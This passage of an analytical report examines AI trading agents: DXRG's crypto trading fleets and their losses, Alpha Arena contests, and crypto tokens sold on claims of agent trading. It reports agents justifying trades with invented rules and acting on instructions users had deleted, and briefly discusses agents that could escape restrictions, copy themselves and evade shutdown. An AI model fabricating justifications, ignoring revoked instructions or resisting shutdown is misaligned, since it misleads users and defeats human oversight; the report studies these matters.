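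Both examples are successes picked with hindsight, and many other tools published in those months probably never had a commercial counterpart. A researcher could test how useful the warning is by checking how many of all the payment servers from early 2025 had a counterpart in a commercial product a year later. This would take fairly little work, because the dataset already exists.

A regulator who sees a cluster of new servers that pay directly in cryptocurrency learns that such payments have become technically easy and who is publishing the tools. That is enough to decide which companies to question, but not to tell how much money agents move or how often they lose it. Stein recommends using tool counts for early scanning, followed by interviews and usage data. Stein also suggests that regulators track agents' share of all transactions and whether agents tend to act at the same time, which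 tool counts can't show.

Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, proposes using financial infrastructure as a chokepoint for monitoring and controlling agents. Banks and payment systems could also count agents' payments, which would avoid the guesswork about downloads, provided they could tell an agent from a person. A transfer from an agent's own crypto wallet would bypass the banks, though the blockchain would record it.

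Stein describes the tool monitor as part of an ongoing collaboration with the Bank of England, but it is unclear how much the Bank still uses it. In its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus*, the Bank set out a plan to monitor AI through a regular survey of financial companies, a consortium on AI and intelligence from supervisors, and left room for other methods. The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements to run simulated markets in which AI agents manage portfolios.

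The surveys suggest that financial companies are more cautious than the growth in tools might imply. In October 2026, 80 percent of respondents to a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Some 46 percent had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy and only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered agents to have limited use in systemically important functions. Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden had said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, but that this could change quickly, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic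 AI*.

These findings are compatible with rapid growth in payment tools, because the Bank's survey covers financial companies, while anyone can publish or install a tool from GitHub. Someone who gives an agent the key to a personal crypto wallet would not appear in the survey.

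## Two fleets of crypto trading agents and how they performed

DX Research Group (DXRG), a laboratory that builds trading agents, has published detailed results from two of its own fleets, and most agents in each lost money. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, a tournament in early 2026 in which 3,505 agents traded their users' ether. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, September 2026) adds further results from the tournament and reports on DXAP, a later fleet that mostly traded simulated money at live prices.

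### How the fleets worked

In DX Terminal Pro, each user deposited ether in a vault, a smart contract that let an agent trade tokens but not withdraw money. The agents traded 12 memecoins, tokens that people buy as a joke or a bet on their popularity. A program called each agent's model 12 to 15 times an hour and sent it market data, the vault's holdings and the user's settings. The model had to return exactly one tool call: buy, sell or observe. Every swap cost 2.3 percent in fees. The tournament periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value and partly compensated its holders.

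DXAP's agents trade perpetual futures on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. These contracts follow an asset's price and never expire. A trader can bet on a rise (go long) or a fall (go short), and one side regularly pays the other a funding fee that keeps the contract close to the asset's price. The trader puts up collateral worth only part of the position. Leverage is the size of the position divided by this collateral, so $1,000 at 5 times leverage controls a $5,000 position, and a 1 percent price move changes the collateral by 5 percent. The exchange liquidates (closes) the position when losses have used up nearly all the collateral. The papers give many returns in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

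| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 February to 18 March 2026 | From 8 June 2026, with data to 15 August |
| Agents | 3,505 | 500 to 599 in total, 91 to 117 active at a time |
| Money | 4,984 ether from users | Mostly simulated accounts of 10,000 dollars |
| Market | 12 memecoins | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Main model | Qwen3-235B | Qwen 3.7 Plus |
| Activity | 7.5 million model calls, about 300,000 blockchain actions | 231,638 turns, 14,596 completed orders |

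DXAP also handles a little real money. Six of 19 users placed 5,035 real orders on positions of $14 to $2,000. Barton and colleagues flag these orders but analyse them together with the simulated ones, so we can't tell whether real money changed how users set up their agents.

### Who chose the trades

Users in DXRG's tournament could change their agent's instructions, pause it, withdraw ether it had not spent, or trigger an emergency sale. This was more control than DXRG's publicity suggested. DXRG advertised the tournament with the words "no human trading allowed", and when trading began, DXRG (2026) announced that over 1,500 traders had deposited more than 6.1 million dollars and "can only watch".

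Users could also order individual trades. The prompt template required agents to carry out high-priority instructions, such as "buy now" or "sell 50%", immediately if possible. A user who typed one of these had chosen the trade, even without a buy button. The total of 300,000 blockchain actions is therefore an upper bound on the trades that agents chose themselves.

The blockchain records the swaps, but the evidence that a model produced a given order comes from DXRG's own logs. These logs link each user's settings to the prompt, the model's output and the resulting transaction.

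### Sliders, strategy text and the displayed list

Users in both fleets steered their agents with five sliders, each set from 1 to 5, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification. They could also write a strategy in their own words, with a priority and an expiry date. A program turned both into text in the prompt, so the slider settings were also instructions to the model, though they were harder to misread than a strategy in the user's own words.

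DX Terminal Pro enforced some limits in code, so they did not depend on the model. They were a maximum trade size, a list of permitted tokens and a cap on slippage (the gap between the expected price and the price obtained). DXRG reports that 99.9 percent of transactions settled successfully, but this counts only orders that had already passed these checks, so it is weak evidence of how often the model got an order wrong.

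The sliders had clear effects. Agents at the lowest activity setting traded in 2.8 percent of rounds, compared with 16.8 percent at the highest. Raising the trade-size setting increased the share of available ether that agents spent, from about 2 percent to about 95 percent. In DXAP, each one-step increase on the risk slider was associated with 0.425 more leverage, which amounts to about 1.7 more when moving from 1 to 5. The fleet's median leverage was 5.

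Users seem to fix much of an agent's behaviour when they set it up, whether through sliders or strategy text. Barton and colleagues conclude that the operating layer determines behaviour more than anything in the strategy text, but their leverage figures don't fully support this. Stable differences between agents account for 60 percent of the variation in leverage, but these include differences in strategy text as well as in sliders. When users named a leverage in their text, agents followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement. DXAP users' text also routinely overrode the frequency slider. In DX Terminal Pro, the sliders are supposed to have overridden conflicting text, yet insistent text raised trading at the lowest activity setting from 1.51 to 3.95 percent of rounds.

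The list of contracts that DXAP displays is better evidence for the operating layer. The prompt shows nine of the roughly 100 contracts: the top three gainers, the top three losers and the three most traded. Displayed contracts received 46.5 percent of new positions, while random picking would have given them 8.9 percent. This alone doesn't prove that the display matters, because agents might look for big movers anyway.

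Barton and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. The list includes the third-biggest gainer but not the fourth-biggest, though their recent price moves are nearly the same. Agents chose the third 290 times and the fourth 160 times. The researchers estimate that agents choose an asset 1.75 times as often when it just makes the list, with an interval of 1.49 to 2.06. A platform could thus steer its users' money by altering what it displays, without changing anyone's instructions.

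DXRG's tests before the tournament also show that agents are sensitive to the layout of a prompt. When Barton and colleagues moved the sentence about the 2.3 percent fee from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of agents' explanations that mentioned fees rose from 3 to 74 percent. Some agents then became reluctant to trade at all. In another test, the designers added minimum rates of observing as a loose guide to pacing, but the model treated them as targets. Agents at activity level 5 traded less than those at level 3 until the designers removed the numbers.

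In testing, agents justified 57 percent of their sales with rules that did not exist, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". Changes to the prompt reduced this to 3 percent, but made-up claims still appeared during the tournament, in 13.3 percent of trades at first and 6.1 percent after three weeks, and in 41 to 54 percent of decisions to observe. These figures are not directly comparable with the test figures for sales, but they suggest that the tests understated the problem.

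Agents can also keep acting on instructions that users have deleted. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. DXAP agents keep notes between turns, and Barton and colleagues treat such notes as a source of contamination. When a user revokes an instruction, the system would also need to clear any copies of it.

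In the tournament, owners who specified exit conditions or changes to settings made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked their agent to outperform or pick winners. Of the 87 owners who used the sliders and the strategy form but never the chat, 41 percent finished in profit. That is only about 36 people, and experienced traders may be more likely to write precise instructions, so the controls themselves may have contributed little to these results.

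### What happened to the users' ether

In total, 16.2 percent of the vaults in DX Terminal Pro finished in profit. The median vault ended with 49.2 percent of the money put into it.

Fees alone could do this to a very active agent. Each swap leaves 97.7 percent of the money, so a round trip (buying a token and selling it again) leaves 0.977 × 0.977, or about 95.45 percent. If prices stay flat and the agent trades its whole balance each time, 15 round trips leave 0.9545¹⁵, or just under half. An agent with a dozen chances to trade every hour could make 15 round trips in a day.

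But fees probably don't explain most of the typical loss. The whole fleet traded about 20 million dollars. If ether was worth 1,000 to 4,000 dollars, that is 5,000 to 20,000 ether, or one to four times the deposits. That works out to between half a round trip and two round trips per deposited ether, which would cost roughly 2 to 9 percent. Unless the smaller vaults traded far more heavily than the large ones, most of the median vault's loss must have come from tokens that fell in price.

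Users deposited 4,984 ether and withdrew 4,589, or 92 percent, which seems hard to reconcile with this median loss. Barton and colleagues do not explain the difference. It probably arises because the median counts every vault equally, while the withdrawal total includes the winners' gains. Only agents could trade these tokens during the tournament, so much of the ether that one vault lost went to other vaults.

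Suppose ten users deposit 10 ether each. Eight get back 4.9 ether each and two get back 26.4 each. Together they withdraw 92 of the 100 ether, but the median user loses 51 percent and only 20 percent of users make a profit. These numbers are close to the real ones.

Owners of large vaults may also have done better than owners of small ones, and users may have withdrawn some deposits that were never used to buy a token. A user who deposited, withdrew and redeposited the same ether would add to both totals. The 92 percent does not mean that a typical user got most of the money back.

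### DXAP against human traders

Over four days in August, DXAP's agents made money on 41 percent of their 353 round trips. A sample of human retail traders on Hyperliquid made money on 50 percent of theirs. The median holding time was about two hours for both groups. Over a week, 15 percent of the active agents were in profit, compared with 53 percent of the human accounts.

The 9-point gap in win rates is uncertain. With 353 trades, the usual margin of error is about 5 percentage points. But positions opened on the same day rise and fall with the same market, and Barton and colleagues warn that margins that ignore this are about 2.5 times too narrow. The wider margin is about 13 points, which is larger than the gap. The human sample also came from a leaderboard, which may have over-represented better traders. And 78 percent of the agents' positions were bets that prices would rise, compared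 with about 60 percent of the humans', so a few days of falling prices would have hurt the agents more.

Even without this comparison, there is evidence that the agents lost money. From 8 June to 26 July, the fleet lost $217,000, mostly in simulated money, assuming a standard fee on trades. Without fees, it would have lost $148,000. On 12 July, no user was in profit overall. Barton and colleagues looked for an edge in eight trading styles, six prompt templates and nine groups of agents, and found no group whose profit they could distinguish from zero.

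One problem was that agents bought after prices had already risen. They opened positions in contracts that had gained more than 0.75 percent in the past hour about 2.5 times as often as they would have by choosing at random. On average, the price had moved 1.4 percent in the position's favour during the four hours before an agent opened it. Over the next four hours, the price moved slightly against the position, but by too little to distinguish from zero. Showing agents a list of top gainers may encourage this, but the discontinuity study measured only which contracts they chose, not how much they lost as a result.

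Barton and colleagues also emphasise missed gains. Some 43 percent of positions could have shown a gain of at least 3 percent at some point within 24 hours, and about half of those closed at a loss. These figures partly reflect hindsight, since nobody can reliably sell at the top. The agents also typically held positions for only two hours, so some of the gains may have come after the positions were closed.

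The simulation makes the results look better than real trading would have. Simulated orders fill at the current market price with no slippage, and the accounts pay no funding fees. The accounts also stay open after losses that would have led to liquidation on the real exchange. Traders sometimes receive funding, so leaving it out could occasionally lower an agent's returns, but a fleet that mostly bets on rising prices in a popular market would usually pay it.

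DXRG built both systems, chose the analyses and has not released the raw DXAP records, which contain user identifiers. It also has an interest in its main conclusion, that the software around the model matters most, because it builds such software. However, it published heavy losses and retracted three earlier results. One was an apparent trading edge caused by a timestamp error. The other two were claims that a particular group was the only profitable one, which failed when the researchers checked which days each group had traded on. The retractions make the remaining claims somewhat more credible, but they also show how easily false patterns appear in this kind of data.

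### Leverage that ignored volatility

A careful trader uses less leverage on an asset whose price swings more, but DXAP's agents did not. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the price had varied over the previous 24 hours. Median leverage was 5 in every group, although volatility in the highest-volatility group was 5.7 times that in the lowest-volatility group.

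At 5 times leverage, a 20 percent fall wipes out the collateral of a long position. In the most volatile group, hourly returns had a standard deviation of 1.752 percent. If hourly moves are independent, the daily standard deviation is 1.752 × √24, or about 8.6 percent, so a 20 percent fall is about 2.3 daily standard deviations. The same calculation for the least volatile group, where the hourly figure was 0.308 percent, gives a daily figure of about 1.5 percent, so the same fall is about 13 standard deviations. Liquidation is therefore realistic in the most volatile group and close to impossible in the least volatile, unless volatility suddenly rises.

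The actual liquidation rates were 0.7 percent in the calmest group and 4.3 percent in the wildest. Some of the liquidated positions in the calmest group probably had much more than 5 times leverage, since a median doesn't show the extremes. The median return also worsened, from a loss of about 0.1 percent per position to a loss of nearly 1 percent. Each position had its own collateral, so a liquidation did not empty the whole account. A position of 5,000 dollars at 5 times leverage puts 1,000 dollars at risk, a tenth of a new account.

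The 205 liquidations made up 3.2 percent of positions but 74 percent of gross losses. Momentum agents, which bet that recent price moves would continue, accounted for 128 of the liquidations (62 percent) with their frequency slider at the maximum. These agents held roughly 11 percent of positions, and about 18 percent of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with just over 1 percent of all other positions. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions.

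A platform could use this to warn users when they choose the combination. It is less clear that lowering the slider would have helped them, because users chose their own settings, and those who choose the maximum frequency probably also write more aggressive strategies.

### Why stating the danger did not help

DXRG tried to make agents more careful by having them calculate and state, before opening a position, the price move that would wipe it out (the liquidation distance). Agents did so in 45 percent of the turns in which they opened positions, but it didn't change the sizes they chose. Positions with a stated distance were liquidated 5.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for the others.

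Stating the distance may not have caused the liquidations. Barton and colleagues think agents with aggressive plans were more likely to state it. The unchanged position sizes are better evidence that the method failed. The researchers attribute the failure to leverage, which was in effect a constant because the user had set it before the agent began its calculation.

The liquidation distance may also have been an unhelpful number to ask for, because at 5 times leverage it is about 20 percent however volatile the asset is. To see which positions were riskier, an agent would have to compare the distance with the asset's volatility. Asking for the distance in daily standard deviations would better test whether agents can restrain themselves, though the answer might still not change the model's trades.

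A more dependable approach is to enforce the limit in the order path, the software between the model's tool call and the exchange. For example, the software could reject any order whose liquidation price is less than six daily standard deviations away. By the arithmetic above, this would allow leverage of about 11 in the calmest group but just under 2 in the most volatile. The software should also cap position size relative to the account, since an agent could otherwise meet the leverage limit by putting up more collateral. Barton and colleagues propose scaling leverage to volatility in this way but have not yet reported a test.

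A fixed rule that closes a position after a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain improved on the agents' results by 0.39 percent per position, with an interval of 0.21 to 0.57 percent. About 60 percent of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. Even the best of the 16 exit rules tested did not make the fleet profitable. The benefit is probably overstated, because automatic sales often happen in fast-falling markets, where slippage is worst, and the simulated accounts have no slippage.

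Controls in the order path can also fail. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions opened but were left without a protective exit order, because the system had reached a quota on such orders and did not retry. Barton and colleagues want to combine the opening and exit orders in one request, so that a position opens only if its protection is in place.

### Herding

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults in DX Terminal Pro bought a token called FEET within one hour. At the peak, they made 441 purchases in a minute. The agents could not message each other, but they all saw the same market data, and each purchase raised the trading volume and price that the next agent saw.

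Barton and colleagues suggest that the shared model, prompt and data amplified speculators' usual tendency to buy whatever is getting attention, but they do not isolate a cause. The model may also have its own biases. In a separate DXRG test that swapped token names but kept the market statistics the same, models chose tokens named after animals more often, even though their explanations cited the market data.

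Users may also have caused the rush, since they could talk to one another outside the system and tell their agents to buy FEET. Their strategies are public on the blockchain, so a researcher could check how many mentioned FEET before the rush. Human memecoin traders also herd, and without a comparison group of humans in the same market, we don't know whether the agents herded more.

The other evidence of herding is weaker. DXRG counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes. But 300,000 actions over 21 days come to about eight per token every ten minutes, even if all 12 tokens survived to the end. If half of these were sales, the threshold of ten is only two or three times the average number of sales, and a popular token may have passed it routinely. One cascade was clearly unusual, with 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN and a median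 gap of 9.5 seconds between sales.

The vaults' holdings also became more alike. The average overlap between two vaults, measured as the number of tokens both held divided by the number either held, rose from 0.30 to 0.47. Some of this increase was inevitable because the tournament kept eliminating tokens.

Barton and colleagues point out that the agents did not all act alike, since 92.9 percent of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the same token. However, a period with 400 purchases and one sale would also count. Stein suggested that regulators track whether agents act at the same time. The balance between buyers and sellers would be a more useful measure for that purpose.

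### Whether a better model would help

In June 2026, DXRG replayed 416 decisions from its production system with Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen 3.7. Barton and colleagues measured how far each model's choice fell short of the best achievable one. The average shortfall ranged from 263.27 to 264.37 basis points, a difference of about a hundredth of a percentage point, and none of the differences between models was statistically significant. Replaying the full set cost $203.61 with Claude and $8.25 with Qwen 3.7 Plus.

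The models differed more in consistency. When Barton and colleagues gave them the same situation three times and required a trade, Claude changed its choice in 35 percent of cases and the Qwen models in 90 to 95 percent. The changes made no measurable difference to returns, because all three models picked contracts about as well as chance. If nothing in the data predicts prices a few hours ahead, even a much better model could not do better in this test. The replay also scored each decision separately, so it could not detect a model that loses money over several weeks by trading too often.

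Alpha Arena, a contest run by the startup nof1, tests models over longer periods with real money. In the first season, each model received 10,000 dollars to trade on Hyperliquid with no human intervention, according to nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. *Zero alpha*, an independent analysis, reports that the models chose among six crypto assets every three minutes. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a survey of crypto investment agents, classes the contest as trading with its operator's own funds, so any losses fell on nof1. The survey distinguishes this from projects that sell tokens to the public on the promise of agent trading.

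The first season ended on 3 November 2025. Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four models lost between 42 and 59 percent, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Together the six accounts lost about 30 percent.

The latest completed season appears to be season 1.5, which ended in December 2025. Eight models traded US technology stocks for two weeks in four separate contests, with $10,000 in each. They lost about a third of the money overall, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. The winner, Grok 4.20, gained 12 percent on average and made money in all four contests, according to a post by nof1's founder, quoted in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. Only 2 of the other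 seven models' 28 results were therefore profitable.

Nof1 was still preparing a second full season in May 2026, in which the models would have web search and more data, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). In late November, Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) still counted only two seasons.

Alpha Arena's models behaved very differently under the same instructions. In one contest of season 1.5, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. Even if the two models were equally good at picking stocks, fees and poor timing could make the extra trades expensive. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Business Standard that language models can't really make money by themselves and need sophisticated software and data around them. His view agrees with DXRG's conclusion, but nof1, like DXRG, has a business interest in it, because nof1's main business is a system for building trading agents.

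The rankings are weak evidence about which model trades best. Grok rose from fifth in the first season to first in the next, and OpenAI's model rose from last to second, though both the models and the markets had changed. Luck can also matter a lot, as DXRG's own data show. Groups of DXAP agents with identical prompt templates ended up about $3,500 apart, and running the same setup 15 minutes earlier or later could turn a small gain into a loss. *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes a university-run test in live currency markets, which removes the commercial interest in selling trading software. But it is hard to separate skill from luck in any contest that gives each model a single account. Running 20 accounts per model, with slightly different starting times, would show how much of the difference between models is due to chance.

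## Crypto investment agents sold to the public

Users of DXRG's tournament deposited ether in their own vaults. Many other people who back a crypto investment agent buy a token its creators issued and have no account with the agent. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, published in May 2026, examines such tokens and other agents that invest in decentralised finance (DeFi), meaning financial services that run on smart contracts.

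### From 1,900 projects to ten

The researchers began with about 1,900 AI-tagged projects from CoinGecko, a site that tracks token prices, and 182 venture-funded ones from the fundraising database Messari. They kept those that used DeFi, existed mainly for investment and claimed to use AI. This left 1,035 projects, which seems high given that the researchers describe most of the original pool as infrastructure such as computing networks. They then excluded bots that people run themselves and picked ten projects, favouring the largest of each type while seeking variety in funding and in how visible the trades were. We therefore can't use these ten to estimate what share of the 1,035 trade.

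Only three of the ten agents actively traded pooled funds: Axelrod, Eliza (the agent of a fund called ai16z) and Alpha Arena. Of these, only Axelrod and Eliza traded with money raised from the public, since Alpha Arena used its operator's own money. Axal and Giza moved users' money between products that pay a yield. The other five gave advice or simulated trades, though one of them, TrueNorth, can also place a trade from a user's wallet if the user approves it.

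The researchers conclude that the vast majority of these agents "do not trade autonomously", but this confuses whether an agent trades actively with whether it acts without human approval. Axal and Giza may well act without approval even though they don't trade actively, while people may be making the decisions for the agents that do.

### How a model's output becomes a trade

ElizaOS, which ai16z popularised in October 2024, is open-source software for building agents. When a message arrives, components called providers add wallet balances, prices and earlier conversation to the prompt. The model then picks an action, such as a token swap, and the action's code carries it out. Afterwards, evaluators update the agent's memory. The core software doesn't include trading, so a developer has to add a plugin for it, such as one that swaps tokens on the Solana blockchain through a service called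 Jupiter.

Virtuals Protocol is a platform on the Base blockchain where developers launch agents and sell a token linked to each one. An agent's planning component chooses among "workers", each of which runs a sequence of functions, some of which send blockchain transactions. As in ElizaOS, developers decide which trading plugins to add. People first buy an agent's token on a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as more people buy. Once the token reaches a set market value, trading moves to an ordinary exchange pool. People can therefore trade an agent's token even if the agent cannot trade.

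Issuing tokens is now easy to automate too. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes an ElizaOS agent that launches memecoins and runs their publicity campaigns.

In interviews for *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, the Eliza team said "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. They hoped to build a marketplace where people supply private information and agents turn it into advice. The Virtuals team said most of its agents were basic connections to outside services, with "not a ton that are advanced execution level". Developers had launched over 17,000 agents on Virtuals by September 2025.

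Two interviews are too few to show how common autonomous trading is, but both teams had an incentive to exaggerate it, which makes their answers more credible. Both also said that successful agents need human trading expertise. This may be true, but it also shifts the blame for poor results from the frameworks to the people who launch agents on them.

### Why a public wallet does not prove autonomy

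Four of the ten projects had public wallet addresses, and the researchers could not verify autonomous trading at any of them. A wallet's signature on a swap does not show whether a person or an agent chose the trade. ElizaOS's open-source code doesn't help much, because outsiders can't see which plugins and settings a particular agent uses.

People began buying ai16z's token while autonomous trading was still a plan. ai16z's *X Space 10-25-24* (2024), notes from a public discussion at launch, describes developers adding wallet balances, prices and a swap function. Two days later, ai16z (2024) set out three phases: testing the technology, paper trading and then trading real assets. By that time, the token's market value had approached $100 million.

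The project also planned to run its agents in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which code it ran. The wallet's key would be created inside it, so that no developer could sign a trade by hand. This would be much better evidence than a public address, but Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that such a proof means little to someone who doesn't know what the code does.

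Investment teams have good reason to keep their code secret, since other traders can copy a public strategy or trade ahead of it. But secrecy lets insiders trade ahead of the fund. Allen and colleagues discuss having a language model inspect the code inside the protected environment, so buyers learn the result without seeing the code. They leave open how reliable such an audit would be against code designed to pass it.

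Even a perfect audit of the code would not show who chose the trades, because a founder could message the agent and tell it what to trade, as users could in DXRG's tournament. The proof would also have to cover the agent's instructions.

### Automation, and agents that no one can stop

The survey by Allen and colleagues comes from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group with industry funding. It disputes the claim that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous. In AI research, an autonomous agent acts on what it perceives and learns rather than on fixed rules. In crypto, people call a smart contract autonomous because it resists tampering and shutdown. A wallet doesn't make an agent autonomous in either sense, because it doesn't make the model more capable and the operator can still switch off the agent's server.

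A wallet gives an agent automation, not autonomy, according to the survey, because it lets software make payments without a person approving each one. Software can do the same through a bank or an ordinary exchange. The survey's definition of "autonomous" is narrower than most people's, and would count an agent that trades unsupervised all night with its owner's wallet as automated. But it usefully corrects advertising that suggests an agent with a wallet can look after itself.

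Allen and colleagues also warn of agents that no one can shut down. Someone could release one deliberately, or an agent built for ordinary work could escape its restrictions and copy itself to other computers. A wallet would matter more here, because the agent could use it to pay for servers. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds limited evidence that agents can support themselves financially for long. In experiments that the IC3 survey cites, models completed many of the steps needed to copy themselves to outside computers but struggled with identity checks. Those experiments predate this year's models, so they are weak evidence about what current agents can do.

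The measures that would prove an agent is autonomous could also make the agent harder to stop. If only the protected environment holds the key, the owners can't move the money when the agent malfunctions. A designer could add an emergency withdrawal, but then buyers would again have to trust whoever controls it. The survey favours spending caps and automatic suspensions built into the blockchain software, which would limit the damage without letting anyone choose the trades.

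### What a token buyer owns

An investor in an ordinary fund can usually redeem or sell a share for roughly its portion of the fund's assets, but the price of an agent's token depends on what the next buyer will pay. Profits in the agent's treasury (the assets it manages) reach token holders only if the project redeems tokens, distributes money or buys tokens back.

The ai16z token was linked to the fund's treasury. The fund launched on Daos.fun, where investors could redeem tokens for the underlying assets at the end of a fund's term or sell them earlier, according to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024). But the term was a year, and the fund held only about $1 million of assets when its market value peaked at $96.6 million in October 2024, so anyone who bought at the peak paid about 100 times the value of the underlying assets.

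Axelrod is a more extreme example. Its tokens were worth 22,691,000 dollars at their peak, while its treasury never held more than 2,244 dollars:

22,691,000 ÷ 2,244 ≈ 10,112

A buyer with 1,000 dollars of tokens at that price had about 10 cents of treasury assets behind them. Doubling the treasury would have added another 10 cents, while a 1 percent fall in the token's price would have cost the buyer 10 dollars. The agent's trading skill therefore had almost no effect on the value of the investment, except that stories about it might attract more buyers.

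Eight of the ten agents for which *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* gives these figures had ratios above 10. The paper puts Vader AI's ratio above 10,000, but the figures it reports give about 5,200. It compares these ratios with those of established DeFi protocols, which are below 1. That comparison is unfair because the assets in those protocols belong mostly to their users rather than to token holders. Listed companies that hold cryptocurrency are more comparable, and they trade at one to three times their assets.

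A high ratio could be reasonable if token holders also owned valuable software, but ai16z's token holders don't seem to have. The project's founder, Shaw Walters, said in August 2026 that he owned the intellectual property and would start again without a token, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026).

### Who gained and who lost

The researchers also calculated profits for 11 Solana-based treasuries and for the 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' tokens. At the end of February 2026, the treasuries were ahead by 34.3 million dollars, mostly on paper, while the holders had lost 191.7 million in total. These four projects show how much the results varied:

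| Project | Wallets | Combined result | Median result | Wallets with a loss | Largest single loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | 323,320 | About −$4.5 million | −$3.93 | 66.6% | $75.5 million |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | +$24.1 million | −$0.01 | 53.8% | $96.8 million |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | +$8.4 million | −$0.19 | 65.8% | $43.9 million |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | About −$166 million | −$29.69 | 78.1% | $56.7 million |

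Truth Terminal's treasury lost money while its token holders gained overall, whereas ai16z's treasury gained while its holders lost overall. The researchers conclude that a treasury's gains and losses do not reliably pass to token holders. Their data support this better than a general claim that treasuries gain while holders lose.

The total of 191.7 million dollars is less reliable than it appears because it depends heavily on a small number of wallets. Aiccelerate DAO accounts for about 87 percent of the total but only 1 percent of the wallets. The four largest single losses in the table add up to 272.9 million dollars, more than the net loss of all the wallets combined.

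Some of these losses may not be real. The researchers inferred purchases from daily changes in each wallet's balance, so they could not distinguish tokens that were bought from those received for free. For example, if a founder received 10 million tokens at a price of 2 dollars and the price then fell to 10 cents, the method would record a loss of 19 million dollars, though the founder paid nothing.

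The treasuries' gains have the same problem, because a rise in the price of donated tokens is not evidence that an agent can trade. When ai16z launched, it received a large amount of degenai, a token linked to another of Walters's agents, and degenai was later among ai16z's largest holdings.

The top 1 percent of profitable wallets (2,590 of 259,016), or about 0.3 percent of all wallets, made 1.81 billion dollars, which was 81.4 percent of all gains. Total gains were therefore about 2.2 billion dollars. Total losses were about 2.4 billion, so the net loss was small compared with either total.

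Most wallets lost money, but the typical loss was small, with medians between zero and about 30 dollars. One person can use many wallets, so we don't know how many people lost a lot of money. Those who bought near the peak and kept their tokens did very badly, since the tokens fell 93 percent on average from their peaks. Solana's own currency fell at most 54 percent from its peak during the study period.

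### Three tests, applied to ai16z

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* proposes three tests for a mature investment agent:

1. Outsiders can verify that the declared software, rather than a person, initiates the trades.
2. The agent makes a profit that justifies its risks, compared with simply holding a major cryptocurrency, in both rising and falling markets.
3. Buyers can see how any value the agent creates will reach them.

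On the first test, ai16z falls short. Its wallet was public, but the researchers could not tell who or what initiated its trades.

The second test is harder to apply. The treasury peaked at about $23 million and held $138,957 at the end of November 2025, yet the study counts the fund as strongly profitable. Both could be true if the fund sold at high prices and then spent or moved the proceeds. But the study also counts transfers out of the wallet as sales, so some of the reported profit may come from tokens that nobody sold. Even a real profit would not show lasting skill, because it would come from a single boom.

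On the third test, buyers initially had a redemption right, but it depended on assets worth a small fraction of what they had paid. The remaining treasury eventually went towards settling a lawsuit.

Two of the paper's three researchers work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment company, and the third works at Ava Labs, a blockchain company. They compare the pattern of gains with that of Ponzi schemes but attribute it to an immature market rather than deliberate design. Their employers benefit if investors accept that explanation. The results make the industry look bad, so these ties seem more likely to have affected the interpretation than the results. The IC3 survey is not a fully independent check because one of its editors, Ari Juels, commented on the paper and is chief scientist at the crypto company Chainlink Labs.

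### Lawsuits over claims of AI trading

In April 2026, a token buyer brought a proposed class action against Walters, his company Eliza Labs and others in a federal court in New York. The buyer alleged that ai16z had advertised a fund as run by an autonomous agent while Walters and other insiders controlled it. According to ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, the complaint cites an October 2024 news report that people operated the agent.

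The suit also concerned the replacement of the original token in late 2025, which increased the supply from 1.1 billion to 11 billion. The complaint alleges that holders of the old token received only 60 percent of the new supply and that the rest went to insiders and private investors. If so, someone who held 1 percent of the old tokens ended up with 0.6 percent of the new ones. Exchanging each old token for ten new ones would have kept that share at 1 percent.

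The project settled by handing over its remaining treasury and other available funds. Walters called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project couldn't afford to fight it, The Block reports. He also told holders to expect no further support or buybacks. The token's total value, once 2.5 billion dollars, had by then fallen to about 305,000 dollars, according to The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'*.

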